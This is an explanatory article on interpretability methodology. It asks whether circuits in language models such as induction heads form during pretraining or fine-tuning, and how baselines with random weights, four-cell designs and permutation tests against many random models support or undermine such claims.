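# Do functional circuits form in pretraining or in fine-tuning? Random-initialisation baselines and distributional tests

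## What does it mean to say that a circuit forms in pretraining?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights in stages, starting with a long stage on general text, called pretraining, followed by shorter stages that turn the model into an assistant or a specialist. Researchers who analyse trained models often find a small group of parts that carries out one recognisable task, such as completing a phrase that has already occurred once. They call such a group a circuit. To find out which stage of training formed it, they usually run the same analysis on three models: one with random weights, one that has only been pretrained, and one that has also gone through the later stages.

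### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stack as a series of additions to a running total, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back. At any depth, the stream is just the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

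Two kinds of layer alternate. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers consist of units called neurons and work on each token position separately. Attention layers move information between positions, and each contains several attention heads that run in parallel. For position i, a head gives a weight Aᵢⱼ to every position j up to that point, and adds to the stream the vector

hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ O V xⱼ

where xⱼ is the content of the residual stream at position j, and V and O are matrices that belong to that head. The weights A settle where the head reads from, and the product O V settles what it carries over. Because the outputs of the heads simply add up, a researcher can switch one head off, or replace its output, and leave the other heads in its layer as they were. The smallest version of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that interpretability researchers still use, has 12 layers of 12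 heads, so 144 heads to examine.

### The stages of training

Training begins with random initialisation, which fills the weight matrices with random numbers from a simple distribution. The layers and heads already exist, but no data has shaped what they compute. Pretraining then adjusts the weights to raise the probability that the model gives to each actual next token in a very large body of text, by minimising −Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

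The public knows little about what happened between that point and the finished product for most models, but Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document every stage in *Olmo 3* and release the data and the intermediate weights. Pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and similar material. Mid-training used 100 billion tokens with a heavier share of mathematics, code and question answering. A third stage trained the model to handle long documents, using 50 billion tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model and 100 billion for the 32-billion one. These three stages produced the base model.

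Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on pairs of prompts and good responses. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the objective as −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ), where xᵢ is a prompt and yᵢ its response, so SFT is still next-token prediction, but on a much narrower kind of text. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the model on pairs of responses, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses and receives a reward for good ones.

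Two details of this sequence complicate a before-and-after comparison. First, the Olmo team put instruction data and written-out reasoning into the mid-training mix to prepare the model for post-training, so a component in the base model may have formed because of instruction-like text rather than ordinary web pages. Second, post-training branches into three models: Think, which reasons at length before it answers; Instruct, which answers directly; and RL-Zero, which goes straight from the base model to RL. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) point out in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that the SFT stage of Instruct starts from the SFT version of Think. A component that Instruct has and the base model lacks could therefore have formed during training on Think's reasoning traces.

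Checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, let researchers locate more precisely when a change happened. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) studies the Pythia models, which each have 154 checkpoints: one at step 0, before any training; ten at steps that double from 1 to 512; and one at every thousandth step from 1,000 to 143,000.

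### Circuits and the tools for finding them

Tigges and colleagues define a circuit as the smallest part of a model's computation that is faithful to the model's behaviour on a given task. Its nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, and its edges are the connections between them through the residual stream. A circuit is faithful if the model still performs the task when everything outside the circuit receives misleading input. In practice, they looked for the smallest set of edges that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. Circuits often contain less than 5% of all edges.

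The best-known example is the induction head. After a text that contains "Mrs Dalloway", a second "Mrs" should make "Dalloway" likely, even if the name never appeared in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains how two heads in different layers achieve this. The earlier head copies into each position a record of the preceding token, so the position of "Dalloway" records that "Mrs" came before it. At the second "Mrs", the later head, which is the induction head proper, matches the current token against those records, reads from the position of "Dalloway", and raises that token's logit. The mechanism counts as a circuit rather than a single part because the later head cannot work without the earlier one.

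Olsson and colleagues also score how well a head fits this description. They show the model a sequence of random tokens and then repeat it, so that memorised phrases cannot help. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). Heads that pass the test appear early in pretraining.

A head can match a pattern without contributing to the model's answers, so researchers also intervene. In activation patching, they replace a component's output on one input with its output on another. For example, given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent model continues with "Mary". If Mary gives the drink instead, the answer becomes "John". Researchers run the model on the original sentence, substitute one head's output from the altered sentence, and measure how far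 the prediction moves from "Mary" towards "John". This sentence-completion task, called indirect object identification, is used throughout the field.

Ablation is a cruder method, in which the researcher removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to an average value, then measures how much performance drops. Olsson and colleagues performed more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads across 34 models. In small models, ablating induction heads greatly reduced the models' ability to benefit from earlier context.

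A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property, such as the grammatical subject of a sentence, from the model's internal activations, without intervening on them. A successful probe shows that a simple classifier can extract the information, but it does not show that the model uses it. Tigges and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer circuits, which come with a causal test.

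### The three-model argument

Suppose a researcher scores each head from 0 to 1 on how well it performs some function, and records the best head's score in each model. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Model | Repeating earlier text | Finding the user's question | Matching pronouns to names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Base model | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
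| Random weights, fine-tuning data only | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The standard argument uses the first three rows. For repeating earlier text, the score is low in the random model, high in the base model and about the same after fine-tuning, so the researcher concludes that the head formed in pretraining and did not change in fine-tuning. By the same reasoning, finding the user's question appears to develop in fine-tuning, while matching pronouns to names appears to begin in pretraining and get stronger in fine-tuning.

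The random row shows whether a score could come from the architecture or the scoring method alone. The random score is not always near zero, but it was in one study of attention heads. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) searched the weights of heads for relations between words, then repeated the search on random matrices with the same mean and spread as the trained ones. In five models, no random matrix passed the threshold. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads, five random matrices passed, compared with 250 trained heads. The base row shows whether the component formed before post-training, and the fine-tuned row shows whether it survived.

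Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, carried out a real comparison of this form. They asked whether small transformers learn who did what to whom in a sentence from next-token prediction alone. They trained four sizes of model on Wikipedia text and tested each on questions such as "Who took a walk?", to which the model must answer by marking a span of the sentence. In the random condition, the transformer blocks kept their untrained weights and only the token vectors and a small output layer learned the task. The pretrained condition froze the pretrained blocks and trained the same outer parts. In the third condition everything learned. For the largest model, the F1 scores (a measure of overlap with the correct span) were 26.1, 44.7 and 65.8. Griffiths and Musolesi express the share due to pretraining as

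E = (F1 frozen − F1 random) / (F1 full − F1 random)

which gives 18.6 / 39.7, or 0.47. In the smallest model it was 0.60. Pretraining's contribution actually grew with size, from 12.1 to 18.6 points; the ratio fell because the gain from full fine-tuning grew faster. A falling E is therefore no sign that larger models learn less about sentence roles in pretraining.

### The fourth cell

Griffiths and Musolesi did not train a randomly initialised model in full on the question-answering task, so these three conditions don't show how much of the 65.8 needed pretraining. That missing case would complete a two-by-two design in which pretraining and fine-tuning are each either present or absent. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) sets out all four cells for image models.

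The last row of the invented table changes the reading of the other three. The head that repeats earlier text still dates from pretraining, since the base model had it. But fine-tuning data alone produces one nearly as good (0.74), so the claim that only pretraining could have made it is false. The head that finds the user's question appears only after fine-tuning, and yet fine-tuning without pretraining yields almost nothing (0.05). Fine-tuning built it out of something that pretraining had supplied. A single quantity, the interaction, expresses the difference:

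I = S(both) − S(pretraining only) − S(fine-tuning only) + S(neither)

It is −0.73 for repeating earlier text, where either stage alone would have been enough, and +0.58 for finding the user's question, where the model needs both stages.

For a long time the fourth cell seemed hardly worth filling, because fine-tuning was short. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) reported that BERT, an early language model from Google, consistently scored lower when fine-tuned from random weights than from pretrained ones. On two of the tasks, random weights with fine-tuning did worse than pretrained weights without it. Post-training has since grown to hundreds of billions of tokens. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (Hassid, Adi and Schwartz, 2026) trained randomly initialised models only on SFT data, about 3.2 million worked mathematics problems or 2.6 million programming ones. A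 7-billion-parameter model solved 43% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition, and a 14-billion-parameter model reached 51% on a competitive programming benchmark. Their pretrained counterparts were 8 to 20% ahead. On an easier mathematics test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored in single digits with pretraining alone, 74.4% with SFT alone and 90.1% with both.

Benchmark scores like these don't show whether the two routes produce the same mechanism. In the one small case where someone looked, the mechanisms differed. Lin (2024), in *Fine-tuned network relies on generic representation to solve unseen cognitive task*, gave GPT-2 a written version of a decision task from neuroscience. The text lists evidence about motion and colour, a cue indicates which of them counts, and the model must choose left or right. Lin trained one copy from pretrained weights and another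 from scratch, then set each attention head to zero in turn. In the pretrained copy, the heads whose ablation hurt performance were mostly in later layers, and their attention patterns looked like general language processing. In the copy trained from scratch, only first-layer heads mattered much, and these attended to the numbers in the prompt. The fourth cell therefore needs a score for the mechanism itself, because a model could reach high accuracy there with a quite different circuit.

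Lin's copy without pretraining also needed ten times as many examples to reach the same accuracy. A low number in the fourth cell is therefore evidence only that fine-tuning alone could not have built a component with that amount of data and training. It might with more.

The two stages can also contribute almost independently. In *Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models*, Maye-Lasserre, Nguyen and Simidjievski (2026) tested pretrained and randomly initialised versions of a network that reads electrical recordings of the brain, each with and without full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised the pretrained version's score by 0.05 and the random version's by 0.06, on a scale where chance is 0, so the gap between them stayed about the same. They kept the networks frozen in their main experiments because, they argue, once task labels update a network, the effects of pretraining can't be separated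 from those of the labels.

### What "already there" can mean

Even a complete set of scores supports different conclusions depending on what the researcher means by "already there". The phrase can stand for any of six claims about the base model:

1. The information is decodable from its activations.
2. A component of that type exists in it.
3. It is the same component as in the fine-tuned model.
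4. The component is as strong.
5. The model uses the component in the same prompts.
6. The model behaves the same on each individual input.

Decodability is the weakest criterion, and Griffiths and Musolesi distinguish it from what they call emergence, which requires the information to be in the pretrained transformer weights. The distinction matters for their main results because the token vectors were still being trained during the test and could have adapted to the task. As a stricter check, they trained probes on each layer before any task training. The F1 scores ranged from 10 to 26% across model sizes. These scores come from only 500 examples and are not comparable with the 44.7 above, but they show that some of the information was already present.

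If a model has induction heads at two checkpoints, they may not all be the same heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) followed individual heads through training and found that many start out as induction heads and later turn into function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task demonstrated by a prompt's examples. The reverse change did not occur. Tigges and colleagues report something similar for whole circuits, where the algorithm stayed the same over training while the heads that implemented it changed.

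A component can form in pretraining and still change in strength during fine-tuning. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) studied backup components, which become active when a researcher removes other parts of the model. It compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of several models, including Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The backups were in the same places in both versions, but instruction tuning increased their effect in Qwen and Mistral. Two neurons that had only weakly counteracted the model's verdict also did so strongly after instruction tuning.

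A model can stop using a circuit that is still intact. *TuCo* (2025), which introduces a way to measure how much fine-tuning contributes to a model's response to each prompt, cites earlier work by Jain and colleagues on synthetic tasks. In that work, fine-tuning formed "wrappers", small additions on top of a pretrained capability that further fine-tuning could easily remove. A wrapper can keep the model from using the circuit underneath. A circuit's use can also change before post-training. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tracked the circuit for the John and Mary task in OLMo-2-1B, a small predecessor of Olmo 3. The circuit's necessity, a measure of how much the task depends on it, was 50 to 70% from 9 billion tokens to the end of the main pretraining stage. After a final phase on about 51 billion tokens of curated data, it was 9 to 13%. Comparing only the end of the main stage with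 a chat model would make this drop look like an effect of post-training.

The strongest claim about two models' behaviour is that they behave identically on every input. Averages such as accuracy cannot support this claim, because two models can have equal accuracy and still disagree on thousands of inputs. Neyshabur and colleagues found that image models with and without pretraining differed more in which images they got wrong than two fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained model did. Even identical behaviour would not show that two models use the same parts, since different attention heads can carry out the same algorithm.

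Developers need to know when a circuit forms to decide where to intervene, and auditors need to know it to decide where to look. Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3 Think lost 62% of the base model's variety of meaning during SFT and a further 4% during DPO, while Instruct lost 38% and 23%, so the stage most worth changing differs between two models from the same base. If a harmful circuit is already in the base model, an audit of only the post-training data will miss its origin.

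## What do networks with random weights already show?

The three-model comparison is easiest to interpret when the model with random weights scores close to zero, as it does on some measures. On others, an untrained model scores about as well as a trained one, and with suitable inputs it can even run something that looks like an induction circuit. The meaning of a high score from a random model depends on what produces it and on what the researcher kept when randomising the weights.

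### Why an untrained network does not score zero

Random initialisation doesn't change the architecture or the input text. An untrained transformer still gives each token its own vector, which the residual stream carries past every layer. The activations at "Dalloway" are therefore similar wherever the word occurs, and differ from those at "Mrs". Any score that rises when a component responds consistently to one word will be above zero in an untrained model.

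Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that random layers can preserve sparse structure in their inputs. Suppose that an activation vector is x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions of all possible features and z lists their strengths, most of them close to zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the features' directions but not their strengths, so the same few features remain active. In simulations, a random two-layer MLP seemed to make its inputs even sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether untrained transformers mainly preserve sparse structure or add it.

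A network's architecture can bias it towards simple functions before any training. Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, filled small networks with random weights, evaluated them on a regular grid of inputs and measured the complexity of the resulting functions, for example by their share of high frequencies. Networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, almost always computed smooth, simple functions. Residual connections and layer normalisation, two standard parts of a transformer, also biased networks towards simplicity. Transformers with random weights likewise produced sequences of low complexity. If the quantity under study is smooth or repetitive, an untrained network may therefore match it quite well.

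Untrained language models predict some tokens more often than others. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed 2,000 sequences of random tokens to a small untrained GPT-2 with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Its most common prediction came up 58.5 times as often as it would have if the model had picked tokens evenly. In a version with 1.2 billion parameters, one token was the top prediction for 10.2% of long sequences, and changing the random seed changed which token it was. Li and colleagues trace this to the MLP layers, whose activation functions push all representations towards a shared direction, and to attention, which draws representations closer together by averaging over positions. The effect was much weaker in a small Llama-style model, where no token was the top prediction for more than 0.09% of sequences.

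These preferences also persisted through training strongly enough that Li and colleagues could use them to distinguish models that differed only in their seed. A trait that a trained model shares with its own initial weights may therefore be specific to that seed, and a single random model represents only one seed.

### From saliency maps to sparse autoencoders

The untrained network became a standard check through research on image classifiers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods for making saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that a classifier's decision supposedly depends on. They computed the maps for a trained network, replaced its weights with random ones, either progressively from the output layer down or in one layer at a time, and computed the maps again. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change. Plain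 gradients and GradCAM passed this test, but the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that needs neither training data nor a model.

The result could depend on how one compared the maps. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of the network, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map produced by a method called integrated gradients. The rank correlation between the absolute values of the old and new maps also remained high. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

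Heap and colleagues applied the check to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a common tool for studying language models. An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few active units from a very large set. These units are called latents, and researchers hope that each one will stand for one concept. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the stream has dimensions, and 32 latents could be active at once.

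They did this for five variants of each model. The first was the trained model, and the second was a step-0 variant with the weights that Pythia's developers had saved before training. For two more, they filled every weight matrix with Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix. One of these also had random token embeddings, while the other kept the trained ones. The fifth, a control, kept all the trained weights but received a new random vector for every token at every occurrence.

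Heap and colleagues scored 100 latents from each sparse autoencoder (SAE). For each latent, they gave a large language model some passages in which the latent was active and had it write an explanation of what the latent responds to. In the next step, called fuzzing, the model saw passages with certain tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether those were the tokens that activate the latent. The score is the probability that the model rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

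In the largest model, the trained and randomised variants had overlapping scores, while the control stayed near chance. A stable vector for each token was enough for a good score, even if the layers above it had learned nothing. Measures of how well the SAE reconstructs activations followed a broadly similar pattern.

The gap was wider in small models. In Pythia-70M the randomised variants had relatively low scores, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores separate trained from random one-layer transformers. Karvonen and colleagues also found that SAEs recover far more meaningful structure from trained models of board games than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suspect that the subject matter explains the board-game result. In language, a rare concept often comes with a rare word, so sparse structure in the input already corresponds to meaning. But a useful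 chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare.

One measure did separate trained from random models at scale. For each latent, Heap and colleagues took the passages that activate it most and computed the share pₜ of its total activation that falls on each token t. The entropy of these shares, −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ, is zero for a latent active only on "cat" and grows as its activity spreads over different tokens. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the randomised ones, it tended to be lower and did not rise with depth. High entropy alone does not show learning, because the control's latents had it in every layer and nobody could explain them. The later layers of the trained models differed in that their latents were active on many different tokens and still had explanations that worked.

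In the three-model argument, fuzzing scores might be about equal for the random, base and fine-tuned models even if pretraining had contributed something. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may capture learned structure in trained models that the average score misses. Their evidence comes from one family of models and one text corpus, and they call the entropy measure preliminary.

### Random transformers that solve tasks

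Fuzzing scores are simply too easy to satisfy. A harder problem for the three-model argument comes from Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, whose untrained layers did real work. They built two-layer transformers, fixed all attention and MLP weights at their random values, and trained only the embeddings, which turn tokens and positions into vectors, and the output matrix, which turns the final vector into a prediction. There were four tasks:

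- adding two numbers modulo 199;
- returning the value that went with a given marker in a list of up to 30 marker–value pairs (needle in a haystack);
- adding ten-digit numbers;
- deciding whether a string of parentheses is balanced.

| Task | Random layers, embeddings and output trained | Random layers, only output trained | Everything trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 0.4% | 100% |
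| Needle in a haystack | 100% | 17.7% | 100% |
| Decimal addition | 100% | 27.3% | 100% |
| Balanced parentheses | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |

The mechanisms also resembled known ones. In the needle task, each value attended to its marker in the first layer, and the final marker attended to the matching value in the second, the same two steps as in an induction circuit. In modular addition, the learned embeddings formed circles, as they do in fully trained networks. Two diagnostic measures suggested that the algorithm was also the same, adding numbers as if they were angles on a clock face.

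Zhong and Andreas attribute this to what they call subspace selection. A wide random network performs many computations at once in different combinations of its dimensions, and the trained embeddings place the input in a combination where the network performs the right one. These combinations don't line up with individual neurons. In the first layer of the modular addition network, the ten most important directions accounted for 63.6% of the variance in activations, but the ten most variable neurons accounted for only 3.3%. A study that scores neurons one at a time could easily miss such a circuit.

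The method needs wide networks and works badly on tasks that require storing information. Accuracy on the needle task fell to 7.5% with 16 dimensions instead of 1,024. Random transformers memorised only 4.5% of a set of arbitrary associations, compared with 80.5% for fully trained ones. On simple children's stories, a random transformer with a width of 512 did about as well as a fully trained one with a width of 32. The random transformer's sentences were mostly grammatical but made little sense. When Zhong and Andreas had random transformers imitate other small transformers, the error rose sharply as the target's width increased from 12 to 16 to 32.

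Were these circuits in the network before training, then? Zhong and Andreas argue that in a sense they were, because only the encoding of inputs and outputs had to be learned. Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026), in *Fixed Universal Transformers*, supply a theorem that supports this view and at the same time shows how little it may amount to. They consider transformers with attention only, without MLP layers or a residual stream. With probability 1, a random network of this kind with L layers of H heads can reproduce exactly any other such network with the same number of layers and heads, given the right embedding matrix. The proof requires the random network to have a width of at least

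m = 2H(Hᴸ − 1)d / (H − 1) + Hᴸ dᵢₙ

for H > 1, where d is the width of a head in the target and dᵢₙ the width of its input. For two layers of two heads, with both widths at 64, this gives 1,024. For 12 layers of 12 heads, as in the smallest GPT-2, it gives about 8 × 10¹⁵, whereas the actual model has a width of 768. Liu and colleagues also prove that any construction that copies the target's attention patterns needs a width above H^(L/2), which is already about three million in this case.

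Liu and colleagues compare their random network to a universal computer and the embedding to a program. On that comparison, the random network contains an induction circuit only in the way that a new computer contains every program it could run. The embedding describes the target, and training has to find that description. The third column of the table above supports this reading, since accuracy was poor on three of the four tasks when Zhong and Andreas left the inputs unchanged and trained only the output matrix. So the circuits are available in a random transformer but not active on ordinary inputs, and a researcher who scores its heads on ordinary text can still find nothing.

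The experiment shows that a circuit can form even if training doesn't change the weights of its heads. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) kept only the query and key weights, which determine where a head attends, at their random initial values and trained the rest of the model. Induction heads still formed, and the model found the right value in a retrieval task 97% of the time. When they fixed the attention pattern, so that each position always read from the same places regardless of the text, accuracy dropped to 11%. A head's attention has to respond to its input, but other parts of the model can learn to supply that input in a form the head's random weights can use.

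This affects how to interpret a change between two checkpoints. A head may start to act as an induction head while its query and key weights stay the same, because the embeddings or earlier layers have changed. Comparing the head's weights before and after would then miss the change, but its behaviour on real text would reveal it. Zhong and Andreas draw a similar lesson for methods that infer a circuit from the weights alone. They don't know whether normal training develops the mechanisms available at initialisation or arrives at different ones.

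### What each baseline keeps

"Random" can refer to several different models, which keep different properties of the trained model. What we can conclude from a gap between the random and trained models' scores depends on which properties were kept.

| Baseline | What it keeps | What a higher score in the trained model shows |
|---|---|---|
| Saved step-0 weights | Architecture, random seed, initial size of the weights | Training as a whole raised the score |
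| Gaussian weights with the trained mean and variance | Architecture, final size of the weights | The arrangement of the weights matters, not only their size |
| Random blocks with trained embeddings | Architecture, trained token vectors | The layers add something that the token vectors lack |
| Trained model with one block reset | Everything except that block | The score depends on that block |
| Network trained on a different task | Architecture, general effects of training | The score depends on this task or data |

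The saved step-0 weights are the natural baseline for studying the history of a particular model, because its training started from them. But training also changes the size of the weights, which affects how activations grow from layer to layer. Heap and colleagues found that their matched Gaussian variants resembled the trained model more closely than the step-0 variant did, and suspect that weight size is the reason. A gap between a trained model and its step-0 weights can therefore come partly from weight size. Matched Gaussian weights remove this difference, but no model passed through that state during training.

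*Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) compared the MLP neurons of two pretrained Google models, T5 and Switch Transformer, with those of models given an ordinary random initialisation. It scored the neurons on 576 yes-or-no distinctions. Most concerned which of two senses a word has in a sentence, and the rest concerned whether a statement of fact is true or the labels in standard language tasks. A neuron's score was the precision with which its strongest activation in a sentence predicted the answer. The best neurons in the pretrained models scored significantly higher than the best in the random ones. Neither pretrained model had been fine-tuned on the tasks, so the difference arose in pretraining.

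Zhang and colleagues then took the top 1% of neurons for each distinction and counted how many neurons each pair of sets shared. In random models the overlap was about 1%, as expected for unrelated sets. In the pretrained models it was much larger, especially between distinctions of the same kind. These results probably differ from the fuzzing results because the scores require different things. Two senses of "bank" share a token, so a neuron that responds only to the token can't distinguish them.

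Zhang and colleagues also tested whether neurons with the same function share an expert in Switch Transformer, which divides its neurons into groups called experts. For the language tasks, the proportion of specialised experts was 0.001 in the random model and 0.219 in the pretrained one. As a further control, they kept the pretrained neurons but assigned them to experts at random, which gave 0.003. For word senses, however, random assignment already gave 0.226, against 0.354 for the real experts. The random model gave only 0.002 for word senses, so using it as the sole baseline would have greatly exaggerated the grouping.

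*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* scored attention heads on relations such as country to capital. The score is the share of word pairs for which a head's weights place the second word among the strongest outputs for the first, usually within the top ten. A head that scores at least 15% counts as a relation head. Words with similar vectors might produce such scores whatever the head's weights, so the paper also tested matched random matrices in place of the head's matrix, keeping the trained embeddings. In GPT-2 XL, five random matrices passed, compared with 250 trained heads, which suggests that perhaps 2% of the trained heads passed by chance.

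Two details weaken this control a little. The study chose the 15% threshold partly by looking at how random heads scored, so the low false-positive rate is to some extent built in. Also, a trained head's matrix is the product of two narrow matrices, which confines its output to a small number of dimensions. A matrix of independent random entries has no such limit, even when its mean and spread match those of the trained matrix. The control also can't show what Zhong and Andreas showed, because its embeddings developed alongside the trained heads and had no chance to adapt to the random ones. The control does support the narrower claim that trained head weights, read through the trained vocabulary, encode relations that similar word vectors alone do not explain.

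Resetting one block at a time, as Adebayo and colleagues did, can show which layers a score depends on. Guided Backpropagation failed this version of the test too, since its maps barely changed whichever layer was reset. In a language model, a drop in the score is harder to interpret because later blocks receive activations unlike any they received in training. A component in block 20 may stop working because block 5 was reset, so the drop shows that the component depends on block 5 but not that it is located there.

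The baselines so far compare trained networks with untrained ones. A network trained on something else is a stricter baseline, and Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) use both kinds in *PHYSSAE*. They studied networks that take a position and a time as input and are trained to produce outputs that satisfy a differential equation. They tested whether the hidden layers encode physical quantities, such as the individual terms of the equation. For each equation, they ran the same analysis on a set of null networks, five untrained and at least 15 trained on other equations. A result counted only if it exceeded the 95th percentile of the null networks' results.

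For the heat equation, whose solution is a smooth bump, a probe could read the relevant quantities almost perfectly from every network, trained or not. For the Burgers equation, whose solution develops a shock, a probe recovered 66% of the variance in the diffusion term, while 95% of the null networks stayed below 8%. Patil and colleagues then wrote down their predictions and tested them on three new equations. Two of the results would have looked equally strong without the null networks. For the transport term in one variant of Burgers, the probe reached 99.6%, against 81.9% for the null networks. For the diffusion term in another variant, it reached 99.1%, against 14.9%.

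A network's SAE latents can exceed the null even if the network has not learned its task. One network almost completely failed to solve an equation for fast-moving waves, with a relative error of 0.98, yet its SAE latents exceeded the null for all four quantities studied.

Patil and colleagues also considered a null that takes much less compute, in which one shuffles the values of a physical quantity across positions and times and compares the real correlation with those obtained after shuffling. Every quantity passed by more than five standard deviations, including those that untrained networks encode just as well. Shuffling destroys the smoothness of the quantity, so any two smooth patterns will look closely related by comparison. Text poses a similar risk. If a researcher shuffles part-of-speech labels across all the tokens in a corpus, "the" no longer has a consistent label, and even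 an untrained model will do better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones because it still represents different words differently.

Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels before training, then trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. That network learned nothing about how images relate to their true labels, so it is another case of training on a different task. The equivalent test for a claim about fine-tuning would be to fine-tune the same base model on unrelated data for the same number of steps. If the component also strengthens there, the content of the original fine-tuning data is not the cause.

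### Randomising the SAE instead of the model

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on activations from two pretrained models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and randomised parts of the SAE instead of the language model. An SAE has an encoder, which decides when each latent is active, and a decoder, which gives each latent a direction in activation space. They fixed the decoder at random directions in one baseline and fixed the encoder in another. In a third, the decoder directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

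The partly random SAEs scored close to fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 on the interpretability of latents, 0.69 against 0.72 on how well single latents match known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on targeted edits of the model's knowledge. A large part of each partly random SAE was still trained, and even the 0.8 limit left up to 36% of a direction's squared length free to change. But Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features. In the more realistic setting, three of four designs recovered only 7 to 9% of these features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

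Their experiment shows how much the usual scores depend on the SAE having learned good directions. It cannot show whether a feature formed in pretraining or fine-tuning, because the baseline SAEs and the fully trained ones use activations from the same trained model. Heap and colleagues instead trained full SAEs on models with random weights. A researcher who claims that pretraining formed a particular SAE feature needs to show that the feature appears neither in a fully trained SAE on a random model nor in a largely random SAE on the base model.

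## How is a trained model tested against random ones?

A single random network gives a rough idea of the score to expect without training, but not of how much that score varies between random networks. In *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) searched GPT-2 small for attention heads that detect repeated words. For each of the 144 heads, Balogh divided the attention from a repeated token to its first occurrence by the attention from an unrepeated token to a random earlier position. Four heads had ratios between 51 and 146, and the fifth-highest ratio was 2.7. A randomly initialised model had no heads like the top four, but testing one such model can't show how often random weights would produce one.

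*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a formal test that uses many random models. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

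The paper reproduces the effect in a BERT model with random weights. It correlates the main directions of variation in each layer with whether each of 300 sentences from film reviews is positive or negative. Some correlations are significant at the 5% level, although the network has learned nothing. Correcting for the number of correlations would remove this error, but it would not help where a score is far above chance and still no higher than a random network's.

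### From a score to a p-value

The test has four steps:

1. Choose a score T for the result, such as a probe's accuracy or the prefix-matching score of a model's best head.
2. Run the analysis on the trained model and record its score, T_obs.
3. Create B random models, run the same analysis on each, and record the scores T₁ to T_B.
4. Count how many random scores are at least as large as T_obs. If the count is b, then p = (1 + b) / (B + 1).

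If 3 of 100 random models match or beat the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant.

Comparing a trained model with random ones, however many, cannot make up for a badly chosen score. One of Balogh's four heads had a ratio of 51, but a later check with fixed-length texts showed that it attended to earlier text whether or not the current token had occurred before, so Balogh stopped counting it as a repetition detector. Random models could not have exposed the mistake, because none of their heads would have reached such a ratio, either by detecting repetition or by attending to earlier text in general.

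In step 3, "the same analysis" includes every choice the researcher makes. The researcher has to train a new probe on each random model. If they report the best of 12 layers in the trained model, they must also use the best layer of each random model. Otherwise the trained model gets 12 chances to score well and each random model gets only one. The random models can be of any kind described earlier, such as with or without the trained embeddings, but the p-value applies only to the kind used.

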